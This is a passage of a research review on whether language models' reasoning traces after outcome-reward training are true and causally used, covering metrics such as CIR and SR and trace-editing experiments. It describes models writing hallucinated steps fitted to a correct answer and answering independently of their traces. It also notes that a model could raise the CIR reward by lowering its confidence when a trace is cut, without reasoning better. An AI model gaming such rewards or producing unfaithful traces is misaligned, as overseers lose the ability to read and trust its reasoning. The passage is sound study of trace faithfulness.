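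The two main studies don't contradict each other about what RLVR does. Wen and colleagues compared a model before and after outcome training and found sounder derivations afterwards. Mang and colleagues started with a model that had already had outcome training, found many false positives, and compared it with one trained with a different reward. They don't report how often the untrained model's derivations were flawed, so their results can't show that outcome training created the false positives. They do show that many remained after outcome training, which agrees with Wen and colleagues' training run.

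Flawed derivations tend to be more common among right answers to harder problems, as in ProcessBench. A base model that has seen the problems can also score well on Pass@K by recalling answers instead of deriving them. Wen and colleagues' best evidence comes from AIME 2025, because the base model couldn't have memorized those answers and its disadvantage on CoT-Pass@K was especially large there. Mang and colleagues used only older problems, some of which Qwen3 may have seen, so their rate of miracle steps might not carry over to new ones.

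The models also range in size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. No study here applied the same human marking to one model before, during and after training.

### What computer-checked proofs settle

Formal proofs avoid most of the trouble with judges. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a model writes its proof in a formal language and a small program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The program rejects proofs that infer a pattern from three cases or cancel an unknown without showing that it isn't zero. Rewarding accepted proofs therefore also rewards valid steps, and the missing proofs that make up most of Mang and colleagues' list would get no reward.

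The checker can't verify that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. If someone mistranslates "positive integers" as "integers", the result may be a flawless proof of a different claim. People still have to compare the two statements, but that is usually much less work than checking the whole proof.

A formal proof also doesn't reveal how the model found its answer. A model could recall or guess f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, then prove that this pair works and that no other does. The proof would be valid however the model found the pair. The prose the model wrote along the way could still contain false statements, because the checker verifies only the formal text.

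## Whether the answer depends on the written steps

Like a formal proof, an ordinary reasoning trace can be correct at every step even if the model got its answer some other way. Readers can't tell this from the trace alone, so researchers cut it short, edit it or train a model without one, and measure the effect on the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) ran such tests before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Accuracy often rose while the answers came to depend less on the traces. Their measures don't test whether the traces are true.

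### Cutting the trace short

Yu and colleagues call their first measure Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). They take a finished trace of T tokens, keep only the first k, and force the model to answer immediately. Let p_k be the probability that it gives the same answer as before, and p_T the probability after the full trace. CIR is the average distance between the two:

CIR = (1/T) × the sum of JS(p_k, p_T) for k = 1 to T.

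JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. Here it works out as

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2,

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. With logarithms to base 2, JS runs from 0 to 1. (The paper doesn't state its base, and natural logarithms would make every score about 30% lower.)

Here is an invented example with only five cuts:

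| Share of trace kept | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | CIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer, trace that matters | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Probability of the answer, trace that doesn't | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | below 0.001 |

In the first trace, the three early cuts contribute 0.53 each and the fourth contributes 0.15, for an average of 0.35. In the second trace, the model gave its answer a probability close to 1 from the start.

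The score also depends on when the decisive step comes. If the probability jumps from 0.10 to 0.90 after the first tenth of a trace, and the model spends the rest checking its work, CIR is only about 0.05, even though the model needed that first step. Cutting a trace removes both its content and the extra computation that writing it allows, so a high score doesn't show which one the model needed.

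### Can a second model follow the trace?

The other measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether a trace is clear enough to lead a reader to an answer. Yu and colleagues delete the answer wherever it appears in the trace, then have GPT-4o mini follow the trace twice, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the two replies match and 0 if they don't.

One trace starts from 91a + 101 = 2103, subtracts 101 and divides by 91. A reader can get a = 22 from this without seeing the question. Another trace, for a small sudoku, contains only the rules and a statement that the missing numbers will be deduced, so a reader can't get the answer from it without seeing the grid.

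SR doesn't compare either reply with the correct answer, so a clear but false trace can score 1. A good derivation can score 0 if it refers to "the given matrix" without copying it out. The researchers call SR permissive because a trace can pass with some steps missing.

### Forty kinds of puzzle

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-3B and 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzle generators whose answers a program can check. The tasks include rotating matrices, counting letters and finding shortest paths. For each task, the team trained the model with GRPO on 20,000 examples, using an outcome reward and allowing up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

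CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. By the end, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so the model's answer was mostly determined before it wrote the trace. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains, which would be 17 of 27 and implies that it didn't fall on any of the tasks with larger gains.

Gains in accuracy correlated only weakly with gains in CIR (0.17, not statistically significant) but more strongly with gains in SR (0.57). Since CIR fell on about half of the tasks, the results support the paper's title better than they support a claim that RLVR generally makes traces less important.

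Many of the low-scoring traces contain very little. On futoshiki, a number puzzle with "greater than" signs, Qwen's trace became a single sentence saying that the player needs to solve the puzzle. A Llama model's trace shrank to "reasoning process here", the placeholder text in its prompt. These traces can't support an answer, but they don't contain a hallucinated step either. If accuracy rises while a model writes traces like these, the traces don't support the gain, but fabrication didn't cause it.

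### Training the same model to answer directly

In the most informative control, Yu and colleagues trained the model again with no trace. They kept the training settings the same but changed the prompt so that the model had to answer immediately.

Where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the model trained to answer directly did at least as well as the model trained to reason, with final accuracy about 5 points higher on average. Where at least one measure was higher, the model trained to reason finished 18 points ahead.

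This is better evidence than a low CIR alone, because it doesn't rely on interrupting a model in the middle of a sentence. It shows that the model could have made the same gain without writing anything, but not how. A model can rotate a small matrix internally by a sound method, just as newer models can link several facts without writing them down. The model could also have learned a shortcut that works only on puzzles from the same generator.

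Earlier experiments with the same control had different results. Valmeekam and colleagues' maze models and Puduppully and colleagues' arithmetic models did far worse when trained without traces. So the ReasoningGym result probably depends on the puzzles being easy enough to solve without written steps.

### Teaching the model to use its trace

A little SFT before RLVR changed the traces considerably. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero and had o3-mini write step-by-step solutions. They trained Qwen to imitate the reasoning, without the separate final answer, and then ran RLVR as before. The scores below are approximate averages at the end of training.

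| Example traces | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% in the runs with more examples. Written steps could therefore help the model, even though its own traces had not helped it on these tasks. The examples may have taught it how to solve the puzzles as well as how to write out a solution, since each trace works through to the result.

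The team also tried adding CIR or SR to the outcome reward:

reward = outcome + β × CIR, or reward = outcome + α × SR.

With either weight set to 1, both measures generally rose and final accuracy stayed about the same. To check that the model wasn't raising SR just by copying the question into its trace, the team also scored the traces with paraphrases of the question removed, and the gains remained.

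CIR has a similar weakness because the model being trained also supplies the probabilities. The model could raise its score without reasoning any better, by becoming less sure of its answer whenever the trace is cut short.

Neither reward requires the steps to be true, and some of the printed traces are plainly false. In one, a model trained with the CIR reward had to find the fewest swaps that would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. It wrote two lists of about 20 numbers each, including 992, 210 and 689, with no calculation behind them, and concluded that the answer was 557. If the lists have one entry per character, the string is far too short to need 557 swaps. In another trace, the model had to count the ones in the binary form of 102,202,527. It wrote out a binary number containing 8 ones and then reported 16, but the correct count is 17.

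### True or false, used or unused

Whether a step is true and whether the answer depends on it are separate questions, so there are four possibilities:

| | The answer depends on the step | The answer doesn't depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| **True step** | The model calculates a subtotal correctly and uses it | The model already has the answer and writes a correct explanation |
| **False step** | The model invents an edge and wrongly concludes that a graph can't be coloured | The model makes an error in an attempt that it later abandons |

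CIR helps to show whether the answer depends on the written steps (the columns), but not whether those steps are sound (the rows). The same score can come from a sound derivation or from a hallucination that the model followed to its answer. Telling them apart requires checking the steps against the problem or the world, as in the checks for graphs, mazes and facts in earlier sections. A low CIR means only that the reasoning behind the answer happened mostly outside the trace, and that reasoning may still have been good.

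An example from Yu and colleagues shows why both checks are necessary. They also trained a model on the hardest level of the competition problems in MATH. Accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42, which looks like the healthy kind of improvement. They print a trace for one problem, which is to find the area of the region where y is at least |x| and at most 3 − |x|. The region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), so its area is 4.5.

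The trained model instead described a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), two of which lie outside the region. It then calculated half of 6 × 1.5 and got 4.5. The answer is correct but the steps are hallucinated, and the trace would probably pass the SR test because anyone who follows it will also get 4.5.

The trace doesn't show whether the model got 4.5 from the triangle by luck or already had the answer and made up a triangle to fit it. Editing the trace could help distinguish the two. If the researchers changed the base from 6 to 8 and the model answered 6, its answer would depend on the false triangle. If it still answered 4.5, the answer might not depend on the triangle, or the model might have corrected the change.

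### Editing a step and watching the answer

Jia and Mu (2026) ran this kind of test on a large scale in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took problems that a model had solved correctly, put a mistake into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The table shows how often the final answer became wrong.

| Problems | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | R1-distilled Qwen 7B |
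|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Harder reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Jia and Mu conclude that traces matter more when a task is harder for the model. Their best evidence comes from similar edits on two tasks: changing a number or operator led Gemma to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic, but in 64.5% on a harder arithmetic task. The overall figure for BIG-Bench Hard is less reliable because the scoring program marked some correct answers wrong. In a random sample, human annotators found that the inserted mistake had led to a wrong answer in 24% of cases, compared with the program's figure of 44%.

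An unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one, because the answer may not have depended on the step, or the model may have corrected the mistake. Jia and Mu tried to separate these cases by having a model judge the continuations, but the share classified as silently ignoring the mistake ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on the judge's instructions.

Models trained to reason at length often recover from errors inserted into their reasoning traces. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, inserted false mathematical facts, wrong steps and irrelevant text into the traces of nine such models. The models usually still reached the right answer, often after expressing doubt with words like "wait". Some disruptions more than tripled the length of the trace, which suggests that the models were responding to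 the inserted text. An answer that stays the same after an edit therefore doesn't prove that the model wasn't using its trace.

The clearest tests use edits that should each produce a specific new answer. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave Qwen3-4B chains of made-up facts, such as "The r of X is Y", so that it couldn't recall the answers. When they replaced an intermediate name in the written steps, the model switched to the answer implied by the new name 88.2% of the time. When they left the text alone and replaced the model's internal representation of the name, it switched 76.9% of the time.

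They take the difference as a sign that text edits exaggerate how much a model uses its steps. But part of the difference may come from the internal method, since replacing the representation of the original fact in the prompt also worked only 83% of the time. Either way, the answers clearly depended on most of the written steps.

Models depend on their traces much less when they can get the answer directly from the question. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had models trace the execution of short programs and then give the output. Qwen3-235B's answer matched its own trace in 74% of cases, but after the researchers altered the trace, the answer matched the new version in only 17%. The code was still in the prompt, so the model could work out the output from that. Ignoring a false trace is often right, but the drop means that the 74% agreement was weak evidence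 that the model had relied on its trace.

Even when an edit changes the answer, the model may be using only part of the trace. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3 on questions they had answered correctly. For the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models on HotpotQA, replacing the answer where it appeared in the trace made 51% to 58% of the final answers wrong, while deleting a supporting step made only 5% to 11% wrong. The models often seem to have copied the answer from the trace without needing the deleted step, although they could also have recovered the missing fact from the passages in the prompt.

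*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) scores each step by slightly changing its numbers and measuring the effect on the model's confidence in its answer, both with the earlier steps intact and with them altered too. On MATH, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a recent open model, had almost no effect under either condition. In one example, a model wrote a correct check of its work, but when the researchers altered the earlier numbers, it ignored the check and gave a wrong answer. The score doesn't distinguish steps that help from steps that hurt, so a false step can score high, as with CIR.

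### Better traces that the model needs less

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's traces while making the model less dependent on them. In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts images and text, to rate picture quality. They then replaced its traces and measured how closely the order of its ratings matched the order of people's ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

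| Trace given to the model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 0.601 | 0.931 |
| Its own, written for another picture | 0.053 | 0.920 |
| Meaningless filler | 0.651 | 0.930 |
| The other model's, for the same picture | 0.861 | 0.909 |

The trained model's traces were more useful, since they raised the untrained model's score from 0.601 to 0.861. But the trained model did almost as well with a trace about the wrong picture. A 32-billion-parameter model still relied on its traces after similar training. Its score fell from 0.819 to 0.393 when the traces were about other pictures.

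The untrained 7-billion-parameter model's results also show a problem with editing tests. A trace about another picture ruined its ratings, but meaningless filler did no harm. A wrong trace can therefore mislead a model even if it doesn't need a correct trace to perform well, so a test that only inserts mistakes would overstate how much the model relies on its reasoning.

Picture ratings may be unusual because the model can see the picture while it answers, but Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, found signs of a similar effect in text tasks. They inserted misleading arguments into the traces of 12 reasoning models, then tested whether the reasoning influenced the result and whether the final answer agreed with the reasoning. Within model families, adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning could lower the share of outputs that passed both tests, even when accuracy did not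 fall. Most failures were inconsistencies, such as an answer that contradicted the preceding reasoning without explanation, so a failure doesn't always mean that the trace had no influence.
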